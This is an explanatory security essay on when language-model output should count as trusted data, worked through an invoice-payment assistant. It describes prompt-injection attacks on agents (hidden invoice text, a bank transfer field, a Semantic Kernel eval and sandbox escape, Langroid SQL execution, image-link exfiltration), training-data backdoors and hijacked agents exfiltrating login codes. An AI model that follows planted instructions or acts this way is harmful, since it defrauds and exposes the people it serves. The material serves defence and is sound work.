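# When a Language Model's Output Should Count as Trusted Data

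## What trust, integrity and provenance mean for a model's output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In the first years of wide use, a person usually read the output. Increasingly, the output goes to another program, which stores it in a database, passes it to a second model, or extracts a number from it and makes a payment. Security engineers have long asked whether a program may rely on data it receives from elsewhere. "Trusted" data is, roughly, data that a program may act on without checking it further.

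Deciding whether model-written text should count as trusted data is hard, partly because people use "trusted" for several different properties, and partly because a model's output depends on more things than most data does.

### An assistant and an invoice

A company runs an assistant built on a language model. A caterer's invoice arrives by email, for $1,840, and it names a bank account ending 7731. The company's own vendor record for that caterer has an account ending 4402. The assistant reads the invoice and produces four outputs:

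| | Output | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | a summary of the invoice | a clerk's screen |
| (b) | a yes/no answer on whether the invoice matches the purchase order | a program that decides what happens next |
| (c) | an amount and an account | a payment call |
| (d) | a row describing the invoice | the company's database |

Nothing in the email settles why the two accounts differ. The caterer may have changed banks, or a thief may have written the invoice.

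Software like this assistant is an *agent*, which in practice means a loop around a model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loop works. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each *tool*, a function the model can request, such as reading the mailbox or sending a payment. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, and the application controls whether the call goes ahead. If it does, the application appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Everything the model receives at a given step is its *context*.

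Each message in the conversation has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the application flattens them all into a single string before the model reads them. This matters because of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the model will read so that the model acts for them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database engine can never run the data. David C argues that models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate channels for instructions and data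 and only predicts what follows a sequence of text.

Planted text can take effect long after the model reads it. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) describe a user who asks an agent to read a report, send it to a colleague and then delete it. The report contains an instruction to delete every file in the folder if a deletion is ever planned. The agent reads and sends the report normally, but the instruction stays in the context and takes effect at the third step, when the agent is due to delete the report.

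Attackers have already tried this on invoices. In October 2026 the email-security firm Sublime Security reported an invoice-fraud campaign that used prompt injection against email agents. The messages carried invoices for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how they hid an extra instruction in white text one pixel high, encoded in characters that a human reader would not see. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), published the same month, covers similar messages found by another firm, Barracuda, that target people and AI assistants at the same time.

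Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and also kept it out of its final reply to the user. In seven, the judges checked only the action, and in two only the reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker seldom can, and the models are of the 2025 generation. But some attacks succeeded against every model, and even at 0.5%, one attempt in 200 works, and an attacker who can send email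 can usually make that many attempts.

### Four properties that "trusted" blurs

*Integrity* concerns who could have influenced a piece of data. The classic treatment is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force and the source of what computer scientists call the Biba model. The report says a subsystem has integrity if one can rely on it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. The aim is to stop outsiders from corrupting something that somebody has already judged sound.

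*Accuracy* is whether the data is right, and data can have accuracy or integrity without the other. If only the company's finance staff can edit the vendor record, then 4402 has high integrity, but it may be two years out of date. The account ending 7731 came in an email that anybody could have written, so it has low integrity, but it may be the caterer's real new account. Calling a value "untrusted" means that the person who chose it might be someone the company has no reason to obey, not that the value is false.

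*Provenance* is the account of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. *PROV-DM*, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard on the subject, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which a reader can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A provenance record is thus evidence for a judgement about trust, but somebody still has to make that judgement.

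Data can seem trustworthy if we check only where it was last stored and not who could write there. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant of a large European digital bank. They sent a customer €0.02 and put a prompt injection in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the record and passed it to the model, and the planted text could turn the reply into a phishing message. The text's provenance looked sound because the bank's own software had fetched it from the bank's own transaction data, but its integrity was poor because anyone who could send the customer two cents could have written it.

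Provenance does not establish accuracy either. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what *influenced* an output from what *supports* it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A complete log of the invoice run might show that the email led to the figure 7731, but that would be no reason to believe the figure.

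*Confidentiality*, the mirror image of integrity, concerns who may see the data. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, if one document is open to readers A, B and C and another to B, C and D, then text derived from both is open only to B and C. Confidentiality rules limit what an attacker can steal through a hijacked agent, but they do not prevent the hijacking. The agent could still send a payment to the wrong account without leaking a secret. The labels from here on are integrity labels.

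### Labels, the join and sinks

An integrity label on a piece of data records who could have influenced it. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with the order T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. Recent work on agents usually puts the better label at the bottom in this way, though the order looks upside down at first.

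The first labels often come from systems a company already has. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that corporate mail servers mark messages from outside as external. The caterer's invoice is therefore labeled U, while the purchase order is labeled T if only staff can write it.

When a program combines data, it needs a rule for the label of the result. The rule is the *join*, written ⊔:

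T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

Anything mixed with untrusted data becomes untrusted. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the general form of this rule, using labels meant to keep data secret. Its argument for how to label combined data carries over to integrity. Suppose a program computes c = a + b. The label of c must be at least as high as the labels of a and b, because otherwise a program could strip the label from either input by adding zero to it. It doesn't need to be higher, because a program could move a and b separately to any place open to both and add them there. So the right label is the lowest one at or above both inputs' labels, called their least upper bound, or join. A *lattice* is a set of labels where every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

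In Denning's definition, information flows from one item to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nothing is copied. In a program with the line "if the answer is yes, pay", the payment depends on the answer even though none of the answer's text ends up in the payment. She calls this an implicit flow. Implicit flow is the whole issue for output (b), because its single word can release $1,840.

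MITRE's report applied the same kind of lattice to integrity, with the order reversed (higher is better, so combining levels takes the minimum). One of its policies, the low-water mark, fits an agent closely. Each time a program reads something, its integrity level drops to the lowest level it has read so far, and from then on it may modify only things at or below that level. Almost fifty years later, David C passes on a rule of thumb for agents that amounts to the same policy. The rule, which comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.

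MITRE saw practical problems with the low-water mark. A program's level can only fall, so a program can lock itself out of files it needs by reading lower-level data, and it must then be restarted. In a variant that lowers the level of files, everything tends to fall to the lowest level in the system. This tendency is now called *label creep*, the term Siddiqui and colleagues use, and it is the main practical drawback of cautious labelling.

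A label has no effect until something checks it, and the check belongs at the *sink*, where data takes effect, such as a payment call, a shell command, a database write or a screen. In the basic policy of Costa and colleagues, the application permits a consequential tool call only if the join of the call's own label and the labels of all its arguments is T. They also allow a finer version, in which the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be T but the body of the message may be U. For the invoice, the decision to pay, the amount and the account would have to be T, but a free-text memo line could be U. If the model copies 7731 from the email into output (c), the check fails and the application blocks the payment.

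Two values are enough for that check, but they discard the names. A richer label lists every possible writer of the data, and its join is set union. If A, B and C could have written x, and B, C and D could have written y, then any of A, B, C and D could have influenced a text made from both. For the invoice:

- purchase order: {purchasing staff}
- emailed invoice: {outside sender}
- anything made from both: {purchasing staff, outside sender}

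The two-value label falls out of this one. Choose the set of writers the company is willing to rely on, and call data T if its writers all belong to that set and U if any does not. Taking the union first or converting to T and U first gives the same result. What the longer label adds is the chance to choose a different set at each sink. A company might let a caterer influence the amount it bills, up to some limit, and let nobody but finance staff influence the account that receives the money. With a bare U on the invoice, a program could not tell the caterer from a stranger. (Neither can the writer set, if nobody has verified that the email came from the caterer. In that case the honest label is "anyone".)

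### Why a model's output is unusual data

An engineer can usually read an ordinary program's code and see which inputs affect which outputs. A spreadsheet total depends on the cells in its range, and the same values give the same total each time. A model's output depends on its *weights* (the numbers fixed in training), the whole context, and chance. Siddiqui and colleagues write it as a draw from a probability distribution p(y | x, C), where y is the output, x is the prompt and C is the set of documents in the context, which can include the model's own earlier outputs. Deciding how to label y, given the labels in C, is a separate problem because any part of the context may have affected any part of y, and nothing in y shows which parts did.

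Suppose output (b) is "yes" but the invoice does not match the purchase order. The model may have misread a figure, which is an error. A hidden line in the email may have told it to approve the invoice, which is contaminated input. Or somebody may have tampered with the weights or the service that runs them, which means the model is compromised. The output is "yes" in each case, so inspecting it cannot show which one occurred.

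A 1977 MITRE report classifies threats in much the same way. Its external threats include one subsystem giving another false data. Its internal threats arise when the subsystem itself is malicious "or, more likely, incorrect". The report left internal threats to program verification, which means proving in advance that the code does what it should. That was reasonable when the subsystem was a few thousand lines of code, but verification is much less help with a model, because nobody can read its weights the way they can read a program.

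Most current work on labels for agents makes a similar distinction. Wu and colleagues assume that a model given only trusted text is itself trustworthy. Costa and colleagues also treat the model as trusted, but note that models make mistakes even when every input is trusted. Labels computed from inputs therefore defend against contaminated input, but a result labelled T can still be wrong or come from a compromised model. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on the Biba model, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but can introduce bad data without reading any. Some of the trust therefore has to rest on the program itself. For example, a model with tampered weights could put a thief's account number into the payment call even if it had read only the company's own records.

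## Choosing the default label for a model's output

A default label is the one an output carries when nobody has written a rule for it. Developers rarely write a rule for every output, so most outputs get the default. The history of SQL injection, a database weakness similar to prompt injection, is a reason to choose the default early. According to David C, researchers described the weakness in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases. Attacks became rare only after a decade of break-ins led developers to adopt better defaults.

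Three defaults compete for a model's output:

- **Always untrusted:** every output is U, whatever the model read.
- **Inherited:** an output is as trusted as the least trusted thing in the model's context.
- **Set by the sink:** each sink has its own requirement, so a program may display a text that it may not execute.

### The three defaults, tried on the invoice

The best-known advocate of "always untrusted" is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community body whose lists of common weaknesses many software teams use. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as any other user and to validate its responses before passing them to backend functions. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that passes the output on gives that person indirect access to the systems that receive it. Microsoft (2026),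 reporting on flaws in its own agent software, likewise advises developers to assume that an attacker controls any tool parameter the model can influence.

This default barely limits the use of the summary (a) and the database row (d). The clerk can still read the summary, and the database can still store the row with a U beside it. Validation gives limited protection for the yes/no answer (b) and the payment details (c), because both can pass a format check even if a thief wrote the invoice. "Yes" is a valid answer to a yes/no question, and the account ending 7731 may be a well-formed account number. The U label protects the company by stopping the "yes" from releasing money and the account number from reaching the payment call.

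For this invoice, the inherited default also labels all four outputs U, because the assistant read an outsider's email. The two defaults differ if the assistant prepares a payment from the purchase order and the vendor record alone and returns the account ending 4402. The inherited default labels that output T, so the payment can go ahead, while "always untrusted" still labels it U, so a person or some further check has to release the payment. The inherited default is more useful, but it also assumes that the application knows everything the model read and that nobody has tampered with the model.

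Costa and colleagues' finer policy for messages already sets the requirement according to the sink. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language models, made a similar argument when OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition. He said security should be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do.

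David C offers a way to work out each requirement. Since an attacker can make a model misuse its tools, he treats the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to them. In this example, that means supposing that whoever sent the invoice could call each sink directly. Putting words on a clerk's screen would gain them little, since they can already email the clerk. Calling the payment system would gain them $1,840 or more. The risk from the yes/no answer depends on the program that receives it. If "yes" puts the invoice in a clerk's queue, the risk is small, but if "yes" triggers the payment, output (b) is as dangerous as output (c).

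However, a requirement at the sink works only if the data is labeled. For example, a payment call that accepts only trusted accounts needs a label showing whether the account is trusted. It is therefore sensible for the output to inherit labels from the inputs and for each sink to check them. "Always untrusted" is still the right rule for the narrower question of how the receiving program handles the characters in the text.

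### How text becomes an attack

Browsers, database engines and shells treat parts of the text they read as instructions. When a program builds that text by pasting model output into a template, the output may contain a character that marks where data ends and instructions begin, and whatever follows that character can run as instructions. Web developers have dealt with this problem for decades. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, describe language models as intermediaries that carry the old attacks to new places.

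Suppose the assistant's web page inserts the summary (a) straight into its HTML, and a hidden line in the invoice gets the model to include a script tag. The clerk's browser runs the script, which can then do most of what the clerk can do on that site. Rehberger (2024) reports in *Trust No AI*, a collection of working attacks on commercial products, that an attack of this kind on DeepSeek's chat application led to full account takeover. The page can prevent this by escaping the summary, which means replacing each "<" with a code that the browser displays as "<" but never reads as the start of a tag.

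Escaping does not cover the links and images that many chat applications deliberately render from a model's formatting marks. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes text from the conversation, which the browser sends when it fetches the image. Rehberger found this flaw in eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot Chat. The remedy is to load images only from approved domains. Terminals have a similar problem, because a model can emit invisible control codes that interfere with the screen or copy text to the clipboard. A command-line program should print such codes as visible characters. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP widened its entry this year to cover both terminals and automatic fetching.

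**Databases.** To store row (d), a program might build an SQL command by pasting the supplier's name between quotation marks. If the name contains a quotation mark, the data ends there and the database engine reads the rest as SQL. A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command with placeholders and the values separately. The engine parses the command before it fills in the values, so they can't change what the command does.

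That protection disappears if the model writes the command itself. Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, had an agent that turned questions into SQL and ran the result. GitLab's May advisory, *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), explains that an attacker could get the agent to run an SQL command that starts a program on the database server. Text planted in the data the agent read back could be enough, even if the attacker never talked to the agent. The attack required a database account with unusually broad permissions, so a more limited account would have contained it. Langroid's developers fixed the flaw by restricting the agent, by default, to SELECT statements, which read data.

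**Shells and Python.** Some programs run model output as code. An early example was LLMMathChain, a component of the LangChain framework that had a model translate a maths question into Python and then ran the result. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, records that prompt injection could make the component execute arbitrary code, and gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10. LlamaIndex, another framework, also ran model output as code. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) reproduces the faulty function, including its author's comment: "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution."

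Those two flaws were easy to see in the code. The one Microsoft reported in May 2026, in its Semantic Kernel framework, was less obvious, because the model supplied only the name of a city. In Microsoft's demonstration a user asks an agent for hotels in Paris, and three things happen:

1. The model requests the search tool, with the city set to "Paris".
2. The tool writes a line of Python that compares each hotel's city with "Paris", pasting the model's value between quotation marks.
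3. The tool runs that line with `eval`, a function that executes text as Python.

An injected prompt could make the model output a quotation mark and some code instead of a city name. Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to open the calculator program on the machine running the agent, and they could have started a more harmful program.

The framework's developers had foreseen the risk, so their tool rejected any line containing a name from a list of dangerous ones and removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers bypassed both measures by starting from an ordinary Python object and using names that weren't on the list. The repaired version relies mainly on a list of what a filter may contain, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few safe functions, and rejects everything else. Such a list is safer because its author does not have to predict every attack.

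When the purpose is to run model-written code, as in a coding agent, no list of this kind will be short enough to help much. The main protection is then a sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the machine. A sandbox only works if the model cannot control what leaves it. Microsoft, for example, found a way out of Semantic Kernel's sandbox. The tools the model could request mistakenly included a helper function that copied files from the sandbox to the host machine, and the model could choose the destination. An attacker could have the model write a malicious program inside the sandbox and then copy it to the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user signs in.

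Escaping, parameterised queries and sandboxes are needed at the sink whatever the label. The apostrophe in a supplier's name such as O'Neill would break an SQL command built by joining strings, even if finance staff had typed the name. Labels can also be wrong because of a bug or a compromised model. But these measures do not replace the label. The account number ending 7731 contains no special characters, so it passes through all of them unchanged and is still the wrong number to put in a payment call.

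### Clean inputs and invented package names

OWASP deliberately leaves accuracy out of its entry on output handling and covers it under "misinformation" in the same list. In the 2026 edition, output handling fell from fifth place to tenth and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. According to Invicti, which sells security-testing software, a vote by practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight and 7,714 recorded incidents made up the rest. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. Public incident records are a patchy sample (prompt injection would have dropped off the list if only incidents had counted), but the gap suggests that practitioners underrate plain error.

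Invented software packages are the best-measured example. Programmers download packages by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. Anyone can then register that name and upload malware under it, which will run on the machine of the next person who follows the model's suggestion. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

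*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names when writing code. Spracklen's team gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 a mixture of real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and questions written by a model, then checked the package names in 576,000 code samples. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models invented 21.7%, for a total of 205,474 distinct invented names. The study's design and figures appear in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which repeats the study on newer models.

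Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Invented names made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The best model of 2024 also had a rate of 3.6%, so the lowest rate had barely changed, although the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five models, though the registries do block some names. The models could not look names up during the test, and some ran with little or no extended reasoning. Newer models, and agents that can search a registry, may do much better.

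Attacks on these names seem rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. But the models also suggested at least 23 other names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

Nobody attacked these models. When a developer asks an ordinary question and the model reads nothing else, the inherited default marks the answer T, because the label depends only on what influenced the answer and not on whether it is correct. The package name in the answer may still be fictitious.

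Better inputs reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python, some of them very small. On average, the models invented 24.7% of the packages they named. When the program first retrieved relevant material and added it to the prompt, the figure fell to 11.5%.

An error of this kind can also spread with no attacker involved. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one invented package name, react-codeshift, to a batch of 47 model-written instruction files for agents, published in October 2025. The name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, 237 code repositories contained it, mostly through direct copying. Eriksen registered the name himself, with an empty package, before an attacker could register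 it and use it to run code on agents' machines. The package then got between one and four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions.

The obvious accuracy check for a package name is to look up whether the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that does this, then applies a second test to the names that pass. Half of the names it flagged did exist, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Anyone can publish to a registry, so an attacker can make an invented name pass the existence check by registering it.

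An accuracy check therefore needs a reference that the model did not write and that outsiders cannot edit. For packages, that could be a list the company's engineers have approved. For the invoice, ordinary code can compare the amount with the purchase order, and the payment program can take the account from the vendor record instead of from the model. The vendor record may be out of date, so a clerk who sees 7731 on the invoice and 4402 on file should call the caterer at the phone number on file, not the one on the invoice. A free-text summary has no such reference. Rehberger suggests citing sources and marking which passages come unchanged from the original, so that a reader can at least compare them.

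### What caution costs

People who build agents object that an assistant is useless if its output is always labeled untrusted. Companies want an assistant that can act on what it reads, which requires other systems to be able to rely on its output.

This objection is weak at low-stakes sinks. A U label excludes an output only from sinks that require T, so the yes/no answer can still be used to choose the invoice's queue. The 2026 repairs also removed little useful functionality. Microsoft told Semantic Kernel's users they could upgrade without rewriting their agents, and the repair still allows the simple comparison that a hotel search needs. Langroid's agent can still answer questions from a database, and developers who want it to do more can restore the old behaviour.

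The objection is much stronger at the payment call. If every output is permanently labeled U, a person must approve every payment, including those the assistant prepared entirely from company records. People who approve things all day tend to stop reading them. Eriksen observes that npx, the command that fetches and runs npm packages, prompts for confirmation before it installs anything, and he thinks most people just press "y". He offers no measurement, but if he is right, a company that asks its clerks to approve everything gets little protection from them. With inherited labels, payments prepared entirely from trusted data can go through without a clerk's approval, subject to the accuracy checks, and clerks can concentrate on cases like the account ending 7731. Some uses will still fail, and David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for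 a language model.

### What each sink should demand

The table gives minimum requirements. "U" means untrusted output is acceptable at that sink once the program has taken the precaution in the third column. The screen counts as low-stakes only while the clerk uses the summary as an overview. If the clerk approves payments based on it, the payment row applies.

| Sink | Minimum label | Precaution whatever the label | Accuracy check |
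|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's screen, output (a) | U | Escape the text; load images only from approved domains | Show the invoice beside the summary |
| Terminal | U | Print control codes as visible characters | Only if someone will act on the text |
| Yes/no answer that picks the next step, output (b) | U if neither step does harm; otherwise T | Accept only "yes" or "no" | Repeat the comparison in ordinary code |
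| Payment call, output (c) | T for the decision, amount and account; U for the memo line | Fixed format; upper limit on the amount | Match the amount to the purchase order and the account to the vendor record |
| Value in a database, output (d) | U, stored with the value | Parameterised query | Compare with the source document before relying on it |
| SQL command that the model wrote | U for reading data the user may already see; T for changes | Permitted statement types only; database account with few permissions | Have a person review any change |
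| Shell or Python | U inside a sandbox; T outside | Sandbox wherever possible; no tool that lets the model move files out | Test the code before using its results |
| File path | U inside one permitted folder; T elsewhere | Work out the full path and confirm that it is in a permitted folder | Confirm that it is the intended file |
| Package installation | T | Install only from a list that staff have approved | Check the publisher as well as the name |

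## Deciding how far to trust the model: in-house, hosted and open-weight

Most labelling schemes assume that nobody has tampered with the model. Costa and colleagues build this assumption into how they compute labels. The application labels the model's answer with the join of the conversation's label and the tool descriptions' label. The model contributes no label, which is equivalent to labelling it T, since joining T with any label leaves that label unchanged.

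The assumption requires only that nobody has corrupted the model or swapped it for a different one. The model doesn't have to resist instructions planted in an email, because an output made from an outsider's email is U whether or not the planted text had any effect. So a company choosing a model needs to find out who could have altered it, which bears on the label, and how easily a stranger's text can steer it, which affects how often the checks at the sinks will have bad outputs to stop.

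### Who could have altered the model

A company can train a model and run it itself. It can also call a model that another company runs, through that company's programming interface (API), or download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own machines.

| Who could have altered | Trained and served in-house | Reached through another company's service | Downloaded weights, run locally |
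|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Own staff and contractors; anyone whose web pages they collected | The developer and its contractors; anyone whose web pages they collected | The same as for a hosted model |
| Weights | Own staff | The developer and the host | The developer; anyone who compressed or re-uploaded the file |
| Serving software | Own staff; authors of the packages they use | The host; authors of the packages it uses | Own staff; authors of the packages they use |
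| Logs | Own staff | The host, except for the customer's own copy of what it sent and received | Own staff |
| **What the user can check** | Data, weights, software and logs | Answers only | The file, the software, the logs, and behaviour under any test; seldom the training data |

Real arrangements don't always fit these columns. A company that downloads a model and trains it further on its own documents controls only the last stage of training. A hosted model may have two suppliers, the developer that trained it and a separate company that runs it.

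Training data is the hardest part of a model to check from outside. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that the major developers keep the origins of their flagship models' training data secret. Publishing the weights does not reveal these origins, because weights contain no links back to the documents used in training.

A company that downloads a model's weights can compute a cryptographic hash of the file (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and compare it with the developer's hash. A match rules out tampering in transit, but the developer's own file may still contain something harmful. The company can also rerun the developer's published benchmarks, which would expose a damaged or mislabeled file.

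A customer of a hosted service can do much less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes the usual position, in which outside auditors work through a fixed user interface and cannot control sampling or internal logging. If the assistant sends $1,840 to the wrong account, the company's only evidence is the text it sent and the text it got back. It may not know the whole context, because some hosts add their own instructions to every request.

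### How few documents plant a backdoor

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. To plant one through training data, an attacker publishes documents that pair the trigger with the behaviour and waits for a developer to collect them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models looked safer on that assumption, because they are usually trained on more data and the attacker would need more documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

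Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if a model produced normal text without the trigger and gibberish after it.

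The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to its job. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard capability tests and behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. A company that tests a model before adopting it would probably miss such a backdoor.

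These results show that planting a simple backdoor takes little data, but not that anybody has planted one in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and a backdoor that redirects payments might need many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that point as inconclusive. In their own tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

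How well inherited labels protect against a backdoor depends on where its trigger comes from. If only the attacker knows the trigger string, the attacker has to get it in front of the model, perhaps by printing it on an invoice. The invoice is already labelled U, so the payment call rejects any output derived from it. A trigger that occurs in the company's own records is worse. For example, a backdoor triggered by a certain caterer's name would activate when the assistant reads the vendor record, and the output would be labelled T.

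In-house training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The company can choose its sources, filter them and keep a record of who supplied the fine-tuning examples. But if it trains on pages from the open web, a stranger can easily publish 250 documents that it might collect.

### How easily planted text steers different models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The tests covered *agent hijacking*, CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models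 to follow malicious instructions. In simulated settings, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives one of the underlying rates: DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

NIST's announcement has an obvious political slant. It quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The gap in hijacking rates is still large enough to matter to a company choosing a model to handle its email. The gap is not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything in its models, since a model with nothing planted in it can still be easy to hijack.

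A model's country of origin is also an unreliable guide. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight Chinese model that CAISI judged was probably the most capable of its kind when it was released in June. CAISI planted instructions with four aims in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of location and aim, it used a development set to find the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on separate cases. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in those cases.

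CAISI then ran an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The American models had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would if a company downloaded it. The test therefore compared the products as customers get them, and part of the gap may come from the added safeguards.

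CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights on machines it controlled. It warns that tests through the companies' hosted services, or through third-party hosts, might give different results, especially on security. The evaluations apply most directly to a company that runs the same weights in the same way. But because anyone can download the weights, an attacker can practice attacks on them for as long as they like.

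An attacker may not need access to the model a company uses. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that succeeded on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but seldom the reverse, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The results also showed no consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a high score on coding or mathematics is a poor substitute for a hijacking test.

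None of these rates changes an integrity label. Whether planted text steers a model once in 200 attempts or once in three, the invoice's sender can influence the output, so the output is U. A lower rate means fewer bad outputs reach the sinks, which helps most at sinks that accept U, such as the clerk's screen.

### Whether a hosted service runs the model it names

A host that charges for a large model can save money by answering with a small one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters and gets one with 7 billion. If the small model answers that customer's questions well, the answers will not reveal the substitution.

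The clearest evidence of mislabeled models comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it, without documenting where they send the requests. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. It then audited 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three popular services, by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this fingerprinting test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the shadow services.

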